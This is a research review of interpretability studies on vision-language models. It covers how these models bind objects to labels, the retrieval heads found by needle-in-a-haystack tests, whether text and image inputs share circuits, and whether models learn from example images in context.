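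Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors, provide a second kind of evidence. Buzeta and colleagues trained probes to identify an object's color from the vector at its shape token. In all three generations, the probes did better on the vision-language model. The color also became readable at the shape in the context before it did at the shape in the label list, which matches the order of steps in the color-based circuit.

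Probes can show that a model contains information, but not that it uses it. Buzeta and colleagues judged that the full set of attention knockouts would take too much compute on models of this size, so they have no direct evidence that Qwen uses the color-based circuit. They interpret the lower readability in the text models as confirming that those models rely on position, but their interchange ratios favor content in every text model.

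### Other differences between the paired models

Even a large and precise shift wouldn't show that images caused it. Vision-language models get a great deal of further training, usually on plain text and long documents as well as images, and any of this could improve retrieval from long texts.

The two Qwen3 models, which show the largest effect, also differ in their final tuning. Qwen3-8B can either reason at length or answer directly, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct is tuned only to answer directly. Buzeta and colleagues used each model's default settings and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right city, so differences in answering style could affect the scores.

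The most direct control would continue training two copies of a text backbone, one with images and one with the same amount of text in sequences of the same length. If only the copy trained with images shifted toward binding by content, images would be the likely cause.

### Locations in an image as labels for objects

Buzeta and colleagues argue that the shift happens because a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its location is useless for binding and the model has to use content. But studies of how vision-language models handle images have found that they do use location for binding.

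*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B with an image of several colored shapes and a caption that described all but one. To finish the caption, the model had to identify the omitted object and name its features. At the last token, the object's location was most distinct around layers 19 and 20, and its color and shape became distinct in layers 23 to 27. The model seemed to find the location first and then use it to look up the features. The paper calls these location labels position IDs.

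They then looked for the attention heads that do each step. In one test, the caption described object A, and the model had to describe object B. They ran the model again with A and B swapped in the image, then inserted one head's output at the last token from this second run into the original run. If the head carried B's new location, the model should give A's color, because A is at that location in the original image. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. In a separate test, they found the heads that retrieve features, mainly in layers 21 to 27.

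The strongest evidence comes from a question that doesn't mention location. The model saw an image of four objects and had to give the color of one identified by its shape. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the key vectors at two locations and used it to swap the location information of two objects without changing the rest of their keys. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's color, with success scores between 93% and 99%.

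Weak position IDs also seem to cause errors. In a grid of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects looked distinct and 59% when many shared a color or shape. For images with shared features, replacing the last token's vector with the average for the same target location in those with distinct objects raised accuracy to 70%.

Assouel and colleagues studied only one model, but Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found similar labels in five, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Their questions ask about an object to the left of, right of, above or below another, so the models have to use location in some form. The study is more informative about where the labels come from. Swapping the whole strips of the image that contained two objects reliably changed the answer, even at the point where the image vectors enter the language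 model, whereas swapping only the image tokens that covered the objects did not. Most of the location information therefore came from the image encoder, which had spread it into the background.

When Cui and colleagues removed this information, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the language backbone formed its own ordering of the objects in its middle layers. So the backbone can still bind by position after image training.

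### Labels that link an image to text

In the shapes task, the model also has to connect objects in an image to labels in text. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, studied a very similar problem in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. An image shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text says the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model has to identify what the sphere contains.

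They tested an idea that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had proposed for text models, in which things that belong together share a vector called a binding ID. The vector at an object's image tokens would then be a sum:

vector for object k = features of the object + binding ID k

An object and its item would carry matching IDs. Saravanan and colleagues estimated the difference between the two objects' IDs and used it to swap the IDs. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 0 and 5%, because the model now gave each object the other's item. Swapping the items' IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 95%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

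The model also still answered correctly when Saravanan and colleagues changed the objects' position numbers in the language model, so these binding IDs don't depend on token order. They may still depend on location in the image, because the objects always appeared in the same two places and changing the position numbers doesn't remove the location information that Cui and colleagues traced to the image encoder.

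### Two meanings of position

These results don't contradict Buzeta and colleagues' measurements, because "position" in their interchange tests means a place in a written list, while position IDs are places in an image. A model could use content to bind words and location to bind objects in images. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to do both, since it has the highest content ratio in the text tests and uses spatial order in Cui and colleagues' images.

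But the results count against the explanation that images make location useless. Location is a good label if it distinguishes the objects within one prompt, even if it doesn't predict the answer. Buzeta and colleagues also shuffled the pairs in their text prompts, so a pair's place in the list was as arbitrary as a shape's place in an image, and the text-only models still used it. If each object had its own image, as in the paper's formal definition of the task, the order of the images would also have provided a label.

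Another possible explanation is that an image presents an object's color and shape in the same tokens, while text puts them in separate words. A model trained on images would learn to read both from the same tokens, and when it returned to text, it might copy the color into the shape token to recreate that arrangement. The knockouts fit this idea. Blocking attention from context shapes to their colors lowered accuracy by at least 0.86 in every image-trained model at the end of training, and by no more than 0.11 in the text-only models.

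Training the small transformer on images with every shape in a fixed place would help separate these explanations. If it still switched to content binding, variable locations would not be the cause. Buzeta and colleagues tested the small model's binding only on text, so it may reproduce how Qwen handles text but not how it handles images. Running the interchange test on image prompts would show whether the small model uses position IDs, as Qwen2-VL does.

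## Finding retrieval heads when the evidence is an image

Researchers can also carry a diagnostic from one setting to another without training a small model. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from text models to images. The test identifies retrieval heads, which are attention heads that fetch an answer from somewhere in a long prompt. They then checked whether the heads they had found with an artificial search task also mattered for real documents.

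### Heads that copy an answer out of a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to find retrieval heads in text models. The experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question about it. One needle gave the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco: "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park".

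While the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if the new token belongs to the needle and the head attends most to that same token inside the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle it copies:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6% of heads qualified. Masking the top 50 brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. One masked model still wrote fluently but gave the wrong answer, recommending going to the beach.

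An ordinary induction head could also score well here. Once the model has written "eat a", the head will match it to the earlier "eat a" in the needle and attend to the next token, "sandwich". The score therefore doesn't distinguish heads that find the right passage from heads that only continue copying it.

### Why the copying test fails for pictures

The test requires an input token identical to the one the model writes. When the model answers "lighthouse" about a photograph of one, the photograph appears in the prompt only as patch vectors, none of which is the word "lighthouse". If the answer is the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evidence may contain nothing to copy.

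In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) scored heads by the location they attended to instead of by token identity. They turned the haystack into images of text and recorded which patches contained the answer. A head scored a hit when it attended most to one of those patches while the model was writing part of the answer. They used this method only for reading text.

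Copying is a narrow criterion even without images. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured attention from the question to the relevant passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by copying. Masking the new set almost eliminated the model's ability to find needles, while masking the copying heads had a much smaller effect. This measure doesn't depend on the words of the answer, so it can also be used with images.

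### Attention to the evidence, minus attention for an empty question

Li and colleagues adopted it. For a question with tokens q and evidence with tokens G, which can be text or image tokens, the score of head h is

S(h) = 1/|q| · Σ_(t in q) Σ_(s in G) A_h(t → s)

A_h(t → s) is the head's attention from question token t to evidence token s. The inner sum is one question token's total attention to the evidence, and the outer sum averages this over the question tokens.

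Some heads attend to certain places whatever the question is. To correct for this, Li and colleagues keep the same haystack, replace the question with "N/A", and subtract the result:

calibrated score = S(h) with the real question − S(h) with "N/A"

Here is an invented example with a three-token question:

| Attention to the evidence | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| From question token 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
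| From question token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From question token 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average, real question | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average, "N/A" | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Calibrated score | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Head Y attends to the evidence more than head X does, but only head X's attention depends on whether the question asks about that evidence.

Calibration matters more for images because they take up so many tokens. In one set of prompts, images in Qwen3-VL averaged about 209 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give such an image about 20 times as much attention as a ten-token sentence, but it would do the same when the question was "N/A", so calibration would largely cancel the difference. Replacing "N/A" with any of four other empty questions changed at most one of the top 58 heads for image retrieval in Qwen3-VL-8B.

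The highest average S(h) published for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one task is 1.77, but the formula can't give a score above 1 because a question token's attention weights add up to one. Counting overlapping stretches of evidence twice could explain this.

The question tokens may also not be the best place to measure attention from. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models draw a box around an object described in words. Masking the heads that attended to the object from the output tokens hurt performance more than masking those that attended to it from the prompt. A score based on question tokens may therefore miss heads that retrieve evidence only as the model answers.

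### Four searches in six models

The haystacks come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*, who joined web pages containing text and images into long documents. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongBench*, produced versions at five fixed lengths, from 8K to 128K tokens, counting text and image tokens together. Li and colleagues used two of the existing tasks and added two variants:

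- In text retrieval, the needle is a sentence such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", and the model has to say what the beacon is.
- In image retrieval, the needle is a small picture pasted inside a larger one, and the model has to choose the option that shows it.
- In rendered-text retrieval, the sentence from the first task appears as a picture.
- In identical-image retrieval, the needle is a separate picture, and the model has to say whether it appears in the document.

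They tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL (7 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion). For each combination of model, task and length, they placed the needle at six depths in each of 20 examples, for a total of 120 prompts. They then selected the top 5% of heads in each model, such as 58 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The scores were concentrated in a few heads, with between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounting for half of the total positive score across models and tasks. For Gemma 3, some of this concentration comes from the architecture. Only about one layer in six can attend to the whole context, and Li and colleagues considered only heads in those layers. If the percentages are shares of all the heads, as their formula implies, Gemma's figure would be about 8% even if every head they considered scored the same.

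### Most of the text-retrieval heads came from the backbone

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with its text backbone, Qwen3-8B, on 128 text-only questions to see whether image training had created new retrieval heads. Of the vision-language model's top 58 heads, 46 were also in the text model's top set. Two random sets of that size would share about three.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Qwen2.5-VL and its backbone, in which the prompts changed along with the model. When Li and colleagues ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's text-retrieval heads on separate sets of 20 needle examples, the top sets shared about 95% of their heads, or 55 of 58, which gives a rough measure of sampling noise. The lower overlap of 46 therefore suggests that later training changed the ranking somewhat, though most of the top heads stayed the same.

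In Gemma3-12B, 34 of the top 39 heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. The version before tuning could already process images, so this comparison doesn't test what happens when images are added to a text model. The overlap is also less striking if the selection covered only the layers that see the whole context, because there would then be 128 candidates, and two random sets of 39 would share about 12.

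Both comparisons cover only text retrieval. They can't show that image-retrieval heads came from the backbone, because a text model has no image-retrieval scores to compare.

Park and colleagues found better evidence on images by testing whether the head positions that mattered in one model also mattered in another with the same backbone. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both use a Llama 3 backbone but have different image encoders, projectors and later training. Masking the 20 head positions that mattered most in one model reduced the other's accuracy at locating objects, from 68.8% to zero in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. The backbone probably influenced which positions became important, because two separate rounds of image training would be unlikely to produce the same ones otherwise.

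### Image-retrieval heads change more with length

The top heads at 8K tokens were not all the top heads at 128K. These are the shares that stayed in the set, averaged over the six models:

| Task | Heads shared between 8K and 128K |
|---|---|
| Image retrieval | 60% |
| Identical-image retrieval | 70% |
| Text retrieval | 71% |
| Rendered-text retrieval | 76% |

Part of the difference may be noise. In Qwen3-VL-8B, separate samples at the same prompt length gave only 85% overlap in the image-retrieval heads, compared with 95% on the other three tasks. But some of it looked systematic. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the image-retrieval heads selected only at 8K were in layer 33 on average, and those selected only at 128K were in layer 52. Li and colleagues suggest that longer prompts need more processing before the model can pick out the evidence.

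The changes in ranking had little effect on the knockout results. Masking the heads selected at 8K reduced image retrieval in prompts of 100K tokens or more to zero and text retrieval to 9.1%. Masking the heads selected at 128K reduced both to zero in prompts of 8K to 35K tokens. The heads selected at both lengths may account for most of the retrieval.

Averages can also hide changes within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that in text models, the heads that retrieve information vary from one generated token to the next, and that other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step.

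### Masking the heads on real documents

Li and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about long PDF documents (MMLongBench-Doc) and slide decks (SlideVQA), with the pages given as images in 128K-token prompts. They set the attention of the top heads from all four artificial tasks to zero at once, both while the model read the prompt and while it answered. Masking the heads only while the model answered did less harm in the needle tests, so some of the retrieval happens before the answer begins.

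| Qwen3-VL-8B, score in percent | Intact | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial image retrieval | 55.0 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 32.2 | 5.7 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |

The heads identified on the artificial tasks clearly matter for real documents. Masking them lowered scores by 42.5 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 62.3 on SlideVQA, while masking random heads lowered them by 16.0 and 18.6. Masking retrieval heads therefore lowered scores by 26.5 and 43.7 points more than random masking did.

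The same heads affected accuracy on four benchmarks of reasoning about images, including MMMU and MathVista. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 when it reasoned step by step. These questions don't require a search through a long document, so the heads seem to do something more general than that kind of search.

These heads also help the model use text. In one thermodynamics problem, the masked model's output included "Not enough information provided". Li and colleagues attribute this to losing access to the diagram, but the written question gave the pressures, temperatures, flow rate and efficiencies. The model apparently failed to retrieve the text as well, which is unsurprising because the mask included text-retrieval heads.

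### What each control rules out

Masking random heads does less damage than masking retrieval heads, but this could be because the retrieval heads are in more important layers. To test this, Li and colleagues masked random heads, matching the number of retrieval heads in each layer. In artificial image retrieval, accuracy fell to 22.8%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary random heads, so some of the damage came from the choice of layers. The document tests have only the ordinary random control, which probably makes the selected heads look more distinctive than a layer-matched control would.

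A head in the right layer could still matter for some reason other than reading the evidence. The path-specific control leaves the 58 heads running and blocks only their attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence. This reduced text retrieval from 100% to 20.6% and image retrieval from 55% to zero. The result is the best support for the claim that the heads matter because of what they read from the evidence. Blocking the same path in random heads, as a matching test, would strengthen that support. The method requires knowing exactly where the evidence is, and Li and colleagues didn't apply it to the documents.

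The original image retrieval task has four options, so a model that couldn't find the needle but still chose an option would be right about 25% of the time. Accuracy under the layer-matched control was already 22.8%, about what guessing would give. Losing more of the ability to find the picture can't explain the further drop to zero, because guessing doesn't require that ability.

The masked model may have stopped choosing an option. In the reasoning tests, it sometimes rejected every option or asked for more information. That could be a reasonable response to not seeing the needle, or the model could have lost the ability to understand the options, which are also images. Counting the valid answers would help show whether it was still choosing. Park and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the masked model nearly always wrote a correctly formatted box but put it in the wrong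 place.

Masking more heads also causes general damage. Li and colleagues varied the number of image-retrieval heads they masked on MMLongBench-Doc and counted answers that repeated a phrase or character until they reached the length limit:

| Heads masked | Accuracy | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 23.3% | 1.0% |
| Top 5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 10% | 3.3% | 28.4% |

They chose 5% for this reason. At that level, repetition can explain at most about six of the 38 points lost. But the main document test masked the combined heads from four tasks, which is more than 5% unless every task selected the same heads. Repetition may therefore have contributed more to the score of 5.7 in that test.

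### Smaller masks and gentler controls

Other experiments show less damage from random masking. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same calibrated score on models that also take in sound. They hid a six-digit number in a video, either as speech or as a banner. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reported the spoken number correctly 98.3% of the time when intact, 96.9% with layer-matched random heads masked, and 0% with the top 5% of retrieval heads masked. A model that can't find the number would be expected to score about zero, because guessing six digits almost never works.

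The effect on documents was much smaller when Wang and colleagues removed only a few heads. Removing 14 image-retrieval heads from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lowered its MMLongBench-Doc score by 5.3 points more than removing matched random heads did. In another model, removing ten lowered it by 2.5 points. In each model, removing the image-retrieval heads had a statistically significant effect on at most one of eight benchmarks.

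*VERA* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified retrieval heads using images of text documents, which are closer to the material it aimed to explain. Masking five of these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its average score on four sets of questions by 4.1 points, compared with 0.7 for five random heads. The loss was largest on questions about scientific papers, where the score fell from 28.4 to 18.8. The effect is therefore in the same direction across these studies, but its size depends heavily on the number of heads masked and the task.

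### What the heads carry, and whether they can find a page

A head's attention to an image patch doesn't show what information the head takes from it. To test what heads take, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pairs of images that differed in one character in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. In a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, they kept the heads' attention weights from the first image but replaced the values at that character's patches with those from the second.

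The changed heads ranked high both for reading text in images and for copying text from a prompt. In ordinary lines of text, changing them multiplied the odds of the second character over the first by about 88 on average, while changing random heads from the same layers multiplied the odds by about two. These heads therefore carry the character's identity as well as attending to its location. The same test on photographs would show whether image-retrieval heads carry an object's identity.

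Li and colleagues also tested the heads in the intact model by using their attention to search documents. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a question and up to 200 pages at a time, and ranked the pages by the attention each received from the selected heads. The top-ranked page contained the evidence for 64.5% of questions, compared with 57.1% for the best existing search method they list.

Averaging attention over all the heads did nearly as well, at 61.2%. That average includes the retrieval heads, which contribute much of the signal, so the result doesn't show that the other heads are almost as good at finding evidence. A comparison with random heads is more informative. When Wang and colleagues ranked pages with 16 heads from the same model, retrieval heads put a correct page first for 56.5% of questions and random heads did so for 38.0%.

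## Whether text and image inputs use the same circuits

Huang and colleagues propose that the modality asymmetry in their testbed arises because training maps the second modality onto a circuit built for the first. If released vision-language models work this way, they should use many of the same components for a task whether it is presented in text or images.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the two directly. They wrote five tasks in matched versions, one with a short text and one with an image, and asked nearly the same question about each. The model had to count one kind of object, do a sum, name the color of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, or judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. These are the accuracies, in percent:

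| Model and input | Counting | Arithmetic | Color by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text | 79.3 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B, text | 49.3 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Pixtral-12B, image | 66.1 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 89.3 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
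| Gemma-3-12B, image | 73.4 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 92.6 |

The models did better with text in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the average gap was 12.7 points.

### Finding a circuit by patching

Nikankin and colleagues started from activation patching to find the components that do a task. Suppose the right answer to a counting prompt is 3, and a second prompt has the answer 2. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the second. If this shifts the model's output toward 2, that component carried information about the count. The experimenter measures the shift using the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers.

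A component here is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. There are far too many to patch one at a time, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which show how sensitive the logit difference is to each component:

estimated effect = |(output on second prompt − output on first prompt) · average gradient|

They averaged the gradient over five blends of the two inputs and ranked all the components at once.

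A circuit is then the top few percent of the ranking. To check that it is large enough, they ran the model with every component outside the circuit fixed at its output from the second prompt:

faithfulness = (LD with only the circuit − LD with nothing) / (LD of the full model − LD with nothing)

LD is the logit difference, and "with nothing" means that every component produces the output it had on the second prompt. To take invented numbers, if the full model has an LD of 4, the model with nothing has −4 and the circuit alone has 2.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that scored above 80% on prompts they had not used for the ranking. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of components and the image circuits 15%.

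A faithfulness of 80% means that the circuit preserves 80% of the model's preference for the right answer, relative to a model that has received only the wrong information. It doesn't mean that the circuit answers 80% of questions correctly.

### Different components, interchangeable steps

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position. The data part covers the text or image, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one, then rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 1 is a perfect match.

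They also swapped parts between circuits. For example, they ran a text prompt with the text circuit's data and generation parts but the image circuit's query part. These are the averages over the three models and five tasks:

| Part | Overlap between text and image circuits | Effect of swapping the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Little change |
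| Generation | 38% | Little change |

So the model mostly uses different components to read a question about a picture and a question about a text, but either set can perform the other's task. A circuit found in this way is one set of components that suffices, and Singh and colleagues had already found that a small transformer can have several heads that each do the same task. The overlap may therefore be low partly because the ranking picks different members of a large group of similar components.

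The overlap figures also have a ceiling that the rescaling doesn't remove. If a text part with 20 components lay entirely inside an image part with 50, the raw overlap would be only 40%. A fairer upper limit would be the overlap between two circuits found with different prompts for the same version of the same task.

The failure of the data swap is harder to dismiss. A word in a list has no single counterpart among the image patches, so Nikankin and colleagues let the swapped components act at every data position. The swapped components still did no better than random ones.

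These results partly support the idea that images use a circuit built for text. The later steps are compatible between the two inputs, but the model has separate mechanisms for converting an image into a form those steps can use. The testbed has almost none of these mechanisms, because each "image" there is a single vector that a projector has already converted.

Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, although its language model, according to Nikankin and colleagues, learned from images during pretraining. Training on both text and images from the start evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same circuit for both.

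But none of the five tasks includes worked examples, so there are no labels to copy and an induction head isn't particularly useful. The testbed's induction head acts at the final position, where the overlap was highest, but the testbed's previous-token head acts at the labels, which these prompts don't have. Nikankin and colleagues also averaged the overlaps for heads and MLP neurons, so the 38% figure doesn't estimate how many attention heads the two inputs share.

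### Moving late image vectors to earlier layers

Since the difference lay in the data, Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors at the image positions with those for the matching text. The two became more similar from layer to layer, but were highly similar only in later layers. By then, the model had already passed much of the information to the question tokens and the last token.

They therefore tried giving the model the late vectors sooner, which they call back-patching. They ran the model once and saved the vectors at the image positions from one, three or five neighboring layers in its second half. They then ran it again on the same prompt and inserted those vectors into earlier layers. The method needs no training. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

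The extra layers of processing might have helped regardless of similarity to text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts. The gains were smaller than for image prompts in about 79% of cases, but text accuracy was often already close to 100%, leaving less room for improvement. For factual recall in two of the models, the control did better than back-patching the image prompts more than half the time. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy.

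They also chose the best layers separately for each model and task from hundreds of combinations, which tends to exaggerate the gain. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the gains were 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma 3, again with layers chosen for the best result. Back-patching probably helps, but more than two thirds of the gap remains unexplained.

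Alignment has to happen earlier in the testbed because a two-layer transformer has little depth for aligning text and image representations after the projector, while a released model can continue the process over dozens of layers. Right after the projector, the similarity between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.16 with the smallest vectors Huang and colleagues tried and 0.07 with the largest.

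Two other studies also point to the step from image to language. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) pairs images that contradict what a model would predict with sentences stating the same fact. On counting, accuracy was 2.8% with the image and 60.4% with the sentence. Because the sentence states the answer, the researchers treat the text score as an upper bound. They attribute the differences between tasks to how well the model accesses the visual evidence, not to how it then chooses an answer.

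*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimates, at each layer, how much of the information behind an answer comes only from the image. That share drops quickly over roughly the first ten layers, as the question tokens take up visual information, and is lowest near the end. Blocking attention to the image in a late layer might therefore have little effect even if the answer depends on the image.

### Function vectors for visual relations

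*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* comes closer to the testbed because its prompts contain examples. Each example consists of a picture and the names of two objects in it, where the second has some relation to the first, such as being above it. The model has to infer the relation and apply it to a new picture. The researchers tested OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B.

They found the heads much as Yin and Steinhardt did in text models, but used prompts whose four examples showed four different relations instead of prompts with shuffled answers. A relation's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect, most of which are in the middle layers.

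To see whether the vector works without examples, the researchers gave the model only a picture and an object's name, and added the vector at the last token. They also tried tuning the vector on 1,000 labeled pictures while leaving the model's weights alone. These are the accuracies on artificial pictures of objects that they had not used before:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Original vector, no examples | Tuned vector, no examples |
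|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The original vectors did at least as well as the examples they came from, but that is a low standard. Each picture has five objects besides the one in the question, so guessing among them would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL scored only slightly higher, at 21.3% and 23.3%. On the main set of artificial pictures, its accuracy rose only from 19.5% with no examples to 26.8% with four.

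A single tuned vector can make Qwen3-VL name the object in a given direction. But much of the information in the vector came from the tuning, so this isn't good evidence that the model builds such a vector from examples.

OpenFlamingo's original vectors differed little between relations. Any two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means they point the same way, and the similarity between "above" and "below" was 0.94. These vectors may mostly carry a general instruction to name an object in the picture. Qwen3-VL's vectors were much more distinct, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.56.

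The method has a larger effect to explain in photographs, where Qwen3-VL's accuracy on relations such as "carrying" and "riding" rose from 39.9% with no examples to 57.7% with four. The untuned vectors also gave higher accuracy than the no-example baseline on both artificial pictures and photographs.

The experiments don't test whether text and images share these heads, because the task has no written version. One could describe the same scenes in words, build a function vector from those prompts and add it to a prompt with a picture. If the model then named the right object, text and images would share at least a representation of the relation.

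### Heads for pictures and heads for words

Jiang and colleagues knocked out heads specialized for different kinds of reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and also studied models from the InternVL and Gemma families. They split reasoning problems into 5,744 smaller questions and assigned each to one of eight functions, such as recognizing objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

Heads useful for visual functions attended mainly to image tokens, and heads useful for language functions attended mainly to text, though some heads attended to both. Knocking out the heads for one function usually impaired that function more than knocking out the heads for another function did. This suggests some separation between modalities, but the visual and language questions also differed in content. Recognizing a shape and recalling a chemical formula would probably require different heads even if both questions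 were given as text.

Jiang and colleagues also report that 18% of the functional heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B serve more than one function. If they counted the top 10% of heads for each function, as in their knockouts, this is less sharing than chance would produce, since about 33% of the heads chosen in eight random sets of that size would appear in more than one set.

The effects of removing heads don't transfer reliably, even between models in the same family. Removing the heads for object recognition lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 54% to 7%, but left the seven-billion-parameter version at 55%. A finding about shared heads in one model may therefore not hold for a larger version.

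### How much models learn from the pictures in their examples

An account of how models learn from example images assumes that they learn from those images at all. In 2024, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues tested this assumption in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* by removing the images from a prompt's examples or replacing them with random ones. When IDEFICS-9B answered questions about pictures with 16 examples in the prompt, these changes lowered its score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Replacing the examples' written questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5 points.

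The images in the examples mattered in tasks without a written question. In captioning, the text of the examples alone improved the score by 31 points over having no examples, and adding the images improved it by another 20. In classification, the labels alone improved accuracy by only 0.47%.

Although classification resembles the testbed's task, the model probably used the 16 examples to learn that each label named the object in its picture, rather than to find a matching picture. If the examples were drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the right class would appear among them less than 2% of the time.

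dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven captioning models with four to nine billion parameters. Most did about as well when the example pictures were completely black. Removing the pictures altogether sharply lowered the scores of two models, one of them the base version of Idefics2. But that probably happened because a prompt with captions and no images looks unlike Idefics2's training data, since black images did no such harm.

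These results seem to conflict with the 20 points that images added to captioning in IDEFICS. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Dos Santos and colleagues picked example images that resembled the one in the question, so the captions described something similar and the model could draw on them without using the example images. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues chose similar examples, they too found no significant loss from removing or replacing the images.

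Newer models don't always benefit from examples either. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports steady gains on ordinary questions about pictures, but on problems that require more reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 32.30% with no examples to 27.22% with three.

Wang and Li compared text and image versions of their odd-one-out task, in which the model has to work out whether to go by color or shape. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B four examples raised its score from 38.8% to 88.4% on the text version, but only from 45.2% to 63.6% on the image version.

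To test whether the model needed the images, researchers made its attention uniform across all image tokens. Its accuracy with four examples fell to 45.4%, the same as with no examples. They conclude that the model must attend to the right parts of the images to benefit from the examples. But if the change also applied to the image in the question, the model could no longer find the odd object there, whatever it had learned from the examples. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell to 0.0%, which suggests that the change did more general damage.

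The example pictures may not be necessary for this task. If the four answers are "gray", "red", "blue" and "green", the words alone show that the model should name a color.

A task like this can't confirm a cross-modal circuit. If accuracy collapses when the induction heads are knocked out, the heads might have been matching pictures, or they might have been copying the form of earlier answers, which a text model can do. Comparing the result with a knockout of random heads would not distinguish these explanations, because the induction heads would be necessary in both cases.

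### Whether Open-MI needs the pictures

Open-MI avoids most of this problem. Nothing in the text connects its invented names to objects, so a model that did not use the example photographs would be right only about half the time, if both names were equally likely and the order of the examples did not indicate the right answer.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-VL model scored 0% on Open-MI without examples, 12.17% with one example, 81.50% with two and 90.33% with four. Part of the first rise comes from the model learning to answer with an invented name, but it needs the photographs to score 80 or 90%. The model showed no such ability to learn from examples on Matching-MI, where it scored 67.67% without examples and between 52.08% and 54.50% with them.

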